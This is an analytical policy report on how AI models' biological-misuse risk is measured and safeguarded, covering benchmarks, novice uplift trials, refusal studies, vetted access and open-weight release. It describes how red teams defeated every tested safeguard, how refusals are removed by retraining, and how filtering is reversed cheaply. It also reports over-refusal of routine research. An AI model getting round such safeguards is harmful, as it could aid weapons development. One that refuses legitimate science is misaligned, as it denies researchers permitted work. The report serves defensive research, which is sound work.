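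Neither developer's definition quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful". The Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement here, and that this makes their results hard to compare.

The measured risk also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's definition compares the model with tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's May 2025 threshold used the online resources available in 2023. Other developers compare each model with whatever is available at the time, including other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". If each of five successive models raised a novice's chance of success by a fifth, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.5. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it may put a careful developer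 at a disadvantage if competitors have already released similar models with weaker safeguards.

The lower thresholds no longer distinguish much between leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High, including the cheapest. Anthropic has difficulty telling whether its models have crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it assumes that they have and applies the safeguards. The harder decisions now concern novel weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic's upper threshold concerned uplift to moderately resourced state programmes, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes.

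### Written questions

Multiple-choice tests of knowledge are the cheapest kind to run because software can mark thousands of replies in minutes. One example is LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of biology research skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that mid-2025 models working alone scored 60.5 per cent on LAB-Bench, while novices using models scored 42.2 per cent.

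The main weakness of these tests is that recognising a right answer is much easier than carrying out an experiment. Public questions also leak. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from LAB-Bench and another public benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It covers practical troubleshooting. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions include images.

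Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. The tests of this format that Zhang and colleagues used had four to ten statements per question. Four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely works. This is partly why experts score only about 22 per cent, even with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resources except colleagues and language models.

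In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos 5.1 now scores 58 per cent. Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average of 22.1 per cent as notable, but leading models passed that mark long ago, so it can't help to rank them.

Small differences in VCT scores don't mean much. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 per cent and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

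A more basic weakness is that experts wrote the questions in technical language. A novice whose experiment failed may not know which details matter, and so may never ask the model such a question.

### Multi-step computer tasks

Longer tasks test whether a model can combine many pieces of knowledge into a plan. Anthropic uses two "long-form virology" tasks, which it developed with SecureBio and two contractors. The model works as an agent with tools, and its complete design is scored using a grading scheme. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It's less clear what passing this threshold means than it is for the VCT, because 0.80 is a fixed number rather than a measured human score.

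Another test, on designing RNA sequences, does have a strong human comparison. Since 2018, the company Dyno Therapeutics has given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a more ambitious OpenAI test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of work in a simulated laboratory, using harmless organisms. It had to handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no instructions after the start. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for what result would be concerning.

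These tasks are closer to real work than written questions, but software still scores whether a design would work. Anthropic plans to retire one DNA-design test partly because its automatic scoring can pass a design that would fail in a laboratory and may reject an approach that would work.

### Novices with and without AI at a computer

Controlled studies measure uplift directly. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave novices difficult biology tasks to do on a computer and compared those with access to language models to those with only the internet. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

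Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, usually did one coding task each, either with or without models. Those with models could switch between several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

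| Average score | Internet only | With models | Experts without models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not reported |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not reported |

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of right answers, not their probability. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so novices with a model were right about three and a half times as often.

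Models did not help with the long-form virology task, probably because everyone, including the internet-only group, received the key scientific paper. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

The study's main weakness is that many of its tasks let a person simply pass on the model's answer. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On another test, of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, novices with models 25.3 per cent and experts 32.5 per cent. The study therefore partly measured the ability of the models themselves, reduced by people who did not always trust or understand them. Only ten participants answered the written questions, and they knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort.

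### The laboratory trial

The most realistic public evidence comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects. The researchers assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

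The participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. Three of the tasks formed the core series of steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff gave safety training but no scientific help. Participants were told only the goal of each task, and had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

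Those in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The models made no measurable difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

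The other results were slightly more favourable to the models. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

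Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. But those who used them more did no better at growing cells, and participants with and without models both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that not having them was a disadvantage.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

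Only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were far lower.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from the 6.6 per cent seen in the internet group to about 12 per cent with models. It had 73 per cent power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent.

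The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without them, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the effect is positive. This is better evidence of a small benefit than the main outcome is, but it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related.

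Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for the models of the time, since even the top of the range is well below the fivefold uplift that forecasters associated with a doubled risk of an outbreak. But the trial could not establish that the uplift was negligible.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

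The studies used many of the same models, so differences between models cannot explain much of the gap. But Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers given on a computer, while Hong and colleagues counted people who completed a whole series of physical tasks.

When every stage of a task must succeed, a low success rate at one stage can hide an improvement at another. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of getting a good plan from 50 to 90 per cent, but only one novice in ten can carry out a good plan by hand. Overall success then rises from 5 to 9 per cent. In a group of 77, that is about three more people, too few to detect reliably.

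The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. At the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval, novices with models would be right about 2.4 times as often as novices without them. That ratio is within the range that the laboratory trial did not rule out, but the two ratios describe different outcomes, so a close comparison would not mean much.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues noted that models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) followed this up for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND by studying the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

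Part of the DNA task was a planning problem that participants could solve at a computer before starting laboratory work. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that, of the 60, 27 had used the wrong components and another four the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

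This changes the success rate for the hands-on part from 12 in 56 (21 per cent) to 12 in 29 (41 per cent). Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 per cent as an upper limit, since the people who planned badly may have been less capable and might also have failed in the laboratory. Even so, the recount suggests that a lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. A better model could remove the planning errors, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

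### What newer models' system cards report

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios using a version of the model without safeguards, and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None gave it a 4, which would mean it equals a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

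In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams, this is weak evidence, but it suggests models can narrow the gap between a trained generalist and a specialist.

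When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described the decision on CB-2, the upper threshold, as much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, did not cross CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results of a similar exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what score would have changed it. This is a fair criticism, because a developer that doesn't state in advance which result would cross a threshold has a lot of room for judgement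 while under commercial pressure.

OpenAI's findings on new threats are similar. Turner quotes two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra and concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons.

These findings mostly concern experts and novel weapons. It would take another trial to find out whether a novice with a late-2026 model would do better in a laboratory than the 2025 participants did.

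### Tacit skill and materials

Sceptics argue that a lack of information was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down, so someone can read a perfect description of a technique and still fail at it for weeks. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, and the Frontier Model Forum agrees that information may not be enough without them. The laboratory trial supports this view, since about 94 per cent of participants did not complete the core tasks even though they had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to arrange.

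Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in SecureBio's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They also argue that basic laboratory skills are common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

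The trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because it relies on tacit skill. But very few people in either group finished the whole sequence in eight weeks, and a better plan would have helped only some of them. SecureBio develops several of the tests in this field, so it has some stake in the view that they measure something important.

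The argument about materials is harder to answer because none of the tests described here measures whether a novice could obtain everything needed without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues left obtaining materials out of their trial, and they warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project on their own.

The trial still offers little reassurance, because developers have since replaced the models it tested several times. Hong and colleagues themselves caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, that models could already guide a motivated user, and called for benchmarks based on the elements an attack needs to succeed.

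The sceptics' case is weaker for attackers who are already trained. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Trained scientists already have the manual skills and may have a laboratory, so trials with novices provide little evidence about the risk they pose. Trials with experts would be more relevant, but they are harder to run because there are few suitable participants and the tasks would have to be closer to dangerous work.

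### When accuracy increases uplift

If bad advice helped keep the success rate down in 2025, a model that hallucinates less may be more useful to an attacker. No study described here tests this directly. A direct test would require giving people otherwise similar models with different error rates and comparing their results on a harmless task. The following argument is therefore an inference, though the evidence points toward it.

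Suppose a project needs ten pieces of advice to all be right. If errors occur independently and the user never notices them, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time gets all ten right in 11 per cent of projects. The table compares this with a more knowledgeable user who corrects half of the errors.

| Share of the model's advice that is right | All ten right, user catches no errors | All ten right, user catches half |
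| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% | 78% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% |

Improving the model's accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent multiplies the first user's chance of success by more than five, and the second user's by a little over two. These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and a person can often try again after a failure, but they show why greater accuracy might help novices most. Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 fits this pattern, since people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

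The effect probably depends on how a developer reduces hallucination. If the model learns more biology, it gives more correct answers and the uplift should rise. If it only learns to abstain when unsure, an attacker gets no additional correct answers but wastes less time on false leads and finds out which questions to take elsewhere. This might still help the attacker, though probably less.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because users who are refused know to look for another route. This is an interpretation, since their study did not assign people to receive one or the other. Giving false answers would also be hard to defend as a policy, because a model cannot reliably distinguish an attacker from a vaccine researcher, and deliberately false answers would violate any reasonable standard on hallucination.

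An attacker who gets unreliable advice can still be dangerous. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Someone who acted on such advice might fail to make anything, or might cause an accident that infected them and other people. No study described here measures how often each outcome would occur, so evaluators cannot assume that a model's mistakes reduce the overall danger.

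Developers should therefore coordinate their tests for hallucination and biological misuse. A standard could require a developer to repeat its misuse evaluation whenever a model's accuracy in biology improves by more than a set amount, even if the developer made the change to reduce hallucination. Uplift studies could also record each piece of false advice, whether the participant noticed it, and what happened next. Rodriguez and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this information from notebooks more than a year after the trial ended.

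## Model safeguards against biological misuse

When a model crosses a capability threshold, or its developer can't rule that out, someone has to decide which safeguards are enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) observed that developers' own safety frameworks list general measures, such as refusal training and monitoring, but leave the specifics open. The closest thing to a public standard for those specifics is an American draft.

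### NIST's draft guidelines on misuse

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of voluntary guidelines on deliberate misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then NIST's unit for frontier AI, published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft has seven objectives and 20 practices, and for each practice it lists records that would show whether a developer had followed it.

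| Objective | What the developer does | Example of a record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecasts the model's abilities, describes likely attackers, estimates likelihood and impact | A risk assessment for each type of attacker and harm |
| 2. Plan to manage it | Matches safeguards to the expected abilities and budgets for them | Steps to take if the safeguards prove inadequate |
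| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | Assesses the risk of theft and maintains sufficient security | A summary of security measures |
| 4. Measure the risk | Tests the relevant abilities and attacks its own safeguards | Test methods in enough detail to reproduce |
| 5. Mitigate it before deployment | Adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and changes or delays the release if necessary | The reasons for judging the risk acceptable |
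| 6. Monitor and respond | Watches for misuse, handles incidents, and protects and rewards people who report flaws | A promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith |
| 7. Disclose | Publishes reports and shares information about practices and incidents | A public transparency report |

Developers do much of the work under the first two objectives before training. They look at evidence from similar models already in use, then write threat scenarios and work out which steps the new model could help with. They count only the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds beyond that of an attacker's other tools.

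Under the draft's third objective, if a model is safe only as long as nobody steals it, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is sufficiently low, and should adjust or halt the work if that changes. This is one of the draft's strongest recommendations. Under the fifth objective, the developer should consider leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning about a model and its safeguards after release.

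An appendix applies this to chemical and biological weapons. It suggests three kinds of attacker outside governments: an organised group with some funding, a trained scientist acting alone, and a person or small group with little expertise. A model might help them overcome technical barriers, such as missing laboratory skills, or operational ones, such as a lack of equipment. It might also motivate them by making a hard project look manageable or reducing the need for collaborators. Developers should prioritise scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much the model would add, and how likely models are to overcome the barriers.

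According to the appendix, a developer can usually publish general methods, broad categories of attacker and the factors used to rank scenarios, but may need to restrict detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios and newly discovered routes to harm. A formal standard could adopt this division almost unchanged.

The draft is much weaker on how much protection is enough. Safeguards should be "proportionate" and risk "adequately managed", but the organisation decides what those terms mean. An auditor would have no set threshold for judging the safeguards themselves, although the draft, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, specifies which risks the developer should look for.

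According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented on the July 2024 first draft. NIST's changes suggest that the experts wanted more detail on testing, separate guidance for biology and cybersecurity, and more weight on marginal risk. NIST also adjusted the text to suit developers of open models and added advice for other companies, such as cloud providers.

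Comments on the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 closed in March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have finalised, replaced or withdrawn the draft since. Its definitions come from the revoked executive order that also led to NIST's generative AI profile. The unit that wrote the draft is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its newer documents, such as the draft on measuring uplift, are narrower. A developer can still follow AI 800-1, but a law or contract that cited it would rely on an unfinished text.

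### Leaving hazardous data out of training

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, sorts current safeguards into five practices: filtering a model's training data, training it further afterwards, monitoring its use, restricting access to it, and testing it before release. The first two change the model, the next two control its use, and testing informs the other four.

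Data filtering uses software to remove documents on hazardous subjects before a model trains on them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an experiment with language models that have 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models resisted attempts to retrain them on hazardous text for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

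Even if developers filter hazardous information out of the training data, a user can still supply it to the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that a model may infer some of the missing information from related areas of biology, and that legitimate researchers also lose any capabilities that filtering removes. Developers can also try "unlearning", which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes as removing specific knowledge after training.

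A standard could require a developer to name the categories of training data it removes, have experts check a sample for documents that the filter missed, and test how much the filtering reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. It would have to apply before training, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can't filter the data without training the model again.

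### Refusals and filters

Most models are trained to refuse dangerous requests. Many developers also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block those that look hazardous. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the model.

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent people. Suppose a model receives a million requests about biology, of which 20 come from people planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those 20 requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop 19 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 is dangerous.

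Real error rates seem to be far higher than 1 per cent in the areas of biology that look most sensitive. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that lets it work as an agent. The study used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard, and ran each task three times.

The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates for both.

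Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model processed the task. For example, the filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks given to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to the vocabulary of subjects such as virology. When they asked models to judge the tasks instead of performing them, some models identified a few more hazards, but the filters blocked so many runs that this evidence is limited.

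Some refusals of routine tasks are justified, since the benchmark includes some research that could be misused. The tasks also over-represent work that looks suspicious, so a typical biologist would meet fewer refusals. Both organisations behind the benchmark, American Wetware and LatchBio, work in biotechnology, where refusals are a nuisance. But the most important result, the low refusal rate on concealed hazards, doesn't support the view that filters are merely too strict.

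*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by staff of the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, found an even wider spread, with refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent across 19 models. Each model was given the same 141 questions about protein design, arranged in sets of three that differed only in how risky the target protein was. Three models failed to refuse even a separate group of questions that any model should decline.

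A high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model is good at telling risky requests from safe ones. A better measure is Youden's J, which here comes to:

J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses either every request or none has a J of 0. A model that refuses 90 per cent of risky requests and 85 per cent of harmless ones has a J of 0.05. One that refuses 80 per cent of risky requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones has a J of 0.75, although it refuses far fewer requests overall. In the study by Weidener and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 per cent lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better at detecting risky requests, so its extra refusals were of safer ones.

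J weights both kinds of error equally, which is hard to defend when one is an inconvenience and the other might contribute to an epidemic. It also cannot capture answers that express reservations and then help anyway, which half of the 18 frontier models gave on the riskiest questions.

Refusals are more disruptive when a model works as an agent, because one refusal can end a project. If a filter has an independent 4 per cent chance of wrongly blocking each step, a 20-step analysis will finish only 44 per cent of the time. Weidener and colleagues summarise an evaluation by Cai and colleagues in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

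A standard could therefore require developers to report both error rates, measured on the same confidential test, and to count blocks by the filter separately from refusals by the model. It should require the test to cover whole projects as well as single questions. It probably shouldn't set one acceptable refusal rate, because a public chatbot and a service for registered laboratories need different rates.

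### Vetted access for scientists

A developer that knows who its users are can apply different filters to different users. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a boundary that developers could use to set these filters. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions for SecureBio's benchmark and sorted them into three sets. The AI Safety Institute's draft has a similar, though not identical, scheme for a model's abilities.

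| | Narrowest, most dangerous | Risky but useful | Broadest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioTIER | "Catastrophe Avoidance", 249 questions: refuse, except for specially vetted biosecurity evaluators | "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern), 149 questions: answer verified researchers | "Related Biology", 144 questions: answer everyone |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Predominantly harmful: highly restricted access and continuous monitoring | High-impact dual-use: check identity and institution, with closer monitoring | Mixed dual-use: basic identity check and monitoring |

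The practical difference, shown in the last column, is that BioTIER would leave a student's question about an ordinary biological subject unrestricted, while the NIST draft suggests an identity check for abilities with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. Most of the benefit to science comes from ordinary subjects, so BioTIER's choice seems better for questions and answers. The NIST draft's stricter rule may be appropriate for an agent that designs and orders materials.

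Safeguards also need to be consistent across developers, because a refusal achieves little if a competitor's model gives the answer, and a scientist who has to prove their identity separately to five companies may give up. Marshall and colleagues intend their categories as a minimum that every developer could adopt, and have set up a public tracker of refusals. A standard could also define what counts as proof of identity and affiliation, how quickly a developer must decide, how an applicant can appeal, and when access expires. Several developers could then rely on one accredited check.

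Checks on affiliation favour people at well-known institutions. A capable researcher who works independently or at a small university in Ghana may do equally valuable work but have less documentation to submit. Vetting also does not protect against a scientist who passes honestly and later misuses the access, so the developer still has to monitor vetted accounts.

### Monitoring accounts and reporting incidents

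It is often hard to judge a person's purpose from a single request, but months of requests from one account may make it much clearer. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users who had hidden their countries asked Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The disclosure shows that monitoring can catch such users, but the number it missed is unknown, and five cases from one company can't show how common such attempts are.

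The draft of AI 800-1 recommends inexpensive automated scanning first, followed by human review of what it flags. This protects privacy better than having staff read large numbers of conversations, though most of the conversations reviewers see will still be innocent. Developers should test the detection system periodically, rehearse their response to urgent cases and agree in advance which events they will report. They should share verified reports with other developers in a common format.

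No such common format exists yet for biological misuse. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), the newest federal guidance on incidents, covers agents that take significant "uninstructed" actions. It excludes actions that an operator or attacker directed, so it would not cover a person using a model to plan an attack. A biological standard would need its own definition of a reportable event and a reporting deadline. It would also need a secure recipient, because reports could contain dangerous information.

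### How government institutes test safeguards

Developers have an interest in finding that their safeguards work. The AI 800-1 draft therefore recommends having an independent red team attack them. The team should have relevant expertise, no conflicting incentives, and at least as much knowledge of the system as an attacker would have. It gets a defined goal, usually a harmless task at least as easy as the dangerous one. If the team has less time or money than a real attacker, the developer should make the task easier to compensate.

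The UK AI Security Institute and CAISSI's predecessor have tested safeguards in roughly this way. OpenAI and Anthropic said in September 2025 that they had given both bodies early versions of safeguards, internal documentation and models with some protections switched off, so that the testers could examine each layer separately. OpenAI said that the British team had sent it more than a dozen reports on its biological safeguards, and that it had changed its configuration, policy enforcement and classifiers in response. Anthropic said that one finding had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than fix a single fault.

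These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. In December 2025 the UK institute published a more useful measure, the amount of expert effort needed to defeat a model's biological safeguards. One model required about 40 times as much effort as another released six months earlier, but the institute still defeated the safeguards of every system it tested.

Expert effort is a promising unit for a standard because it lets an assessor report progress without publishing any weakness. However, the result depends on who the experts are, and the figure falls as soon as somebody shares a working method. A certificate would need an expiry date and a new test whenever the developer changed the model or its filters.

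### Models with downloadable weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, anyone can run the model without any of the safeguards on the developer's servers, such as classifiers and account checks. They can also train it further to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. *Beyond the binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it.

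Data filtering is one of the few remaining safeguards, and it only makes misuse harder. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. This assumes that the person has a suitable dataset and the skill to use it, which may be a larger obstacle than the money.

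Developers have no agreed standard for deciding when to release model weights. CFG points out that in mid-2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high weapons risk, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure ability in virology, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but nothing required the companies to use a common test.

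CFG proposes release tiers that allow more openness for models whose developers can demonstrate more safety. It would prefer an ISO standard but considers the process too slow, so it wants government institutes to develop thresholds and test methods in the meantime. The AI 800-1 draft similarly suggests offering a model through a hosted service first and publishing its weights only after learning how people use it.

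Such a standard should require developers to test the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker could readily make by retraining it and removing its refusals, because testing the model as released would be misleading. If the modified version crosses the capability threshold, no hosted safeguard can justify releasing the model.

Open models also have large benefits. Researchers can inspect them, hospitals can run them without sending records to another company, and countries without a leading developer can build on them. Supporters of open release also reasonably argue that one more open model adds little marginal risk if an equally capable one is already available. But if each developer uses this argument in turn, it produces the same "risk creep" as a moving baseline. A standard could allow the argument only when the comparison model has been through the same tests.

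### Biological AI tools

Rules written for chatbots mostly do not cover biological AI tools, which work with data such as protein sequences. AI 800-1 applies to models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are trained on broad data, though it states that smaller specialised models can also be misused. Many biological tools are small enough for a university group to train, and their developers usually publish the weights, so they may have no user accounts to suspend or conversations to monitor.

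The usual safeguard is to leave data on viruses out of training. Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well this works by training protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about equally well on others. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99 per cent as much for other proteins.

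Excluding this data from training does unusually little harm to the models' usefulness for most of biology, though it does more for people who study viruses. Most of the measured loss in performance came from a single family of viruses, which a standard based only on average performance would miss. Further training on the excluded data restored the performance, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model.

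Filtering a tool therefore protects little unless someone also controls the data. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the nine measures in a RAND plan of August 2026 include protection for both biological tools and datasets. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report, also makes separate recommendations for each.

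Access controls could work for data that laboratories have yet to produce, especially measurements of how particular changes affect a pathogen, but they can do very little about sequences that public databases have distributed for decades. A sensible standard would classify new datasets by the abilities they could give a model, and require an identity check and a stated purpose only for the few in the highest-risk class.

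Managed access to tools works in a similar way. The developer runs the tool on its own servers or gives the weights only to people it has vetted. This restores the developer's ability to monitor accounts and withdraw access, at least until someone passes on a copy.

Because such restrictions have real drawbacks, RAND has tried to specify when they should begin. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), dated 8 December, sets out an "if-then" framework that identifies hazardous capabilities biological tools might acquire, sets a risk threshold for each, and links it to a policy response, including preparations governments can make in advance. Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances, and that current rules do not allow a response in near real time.

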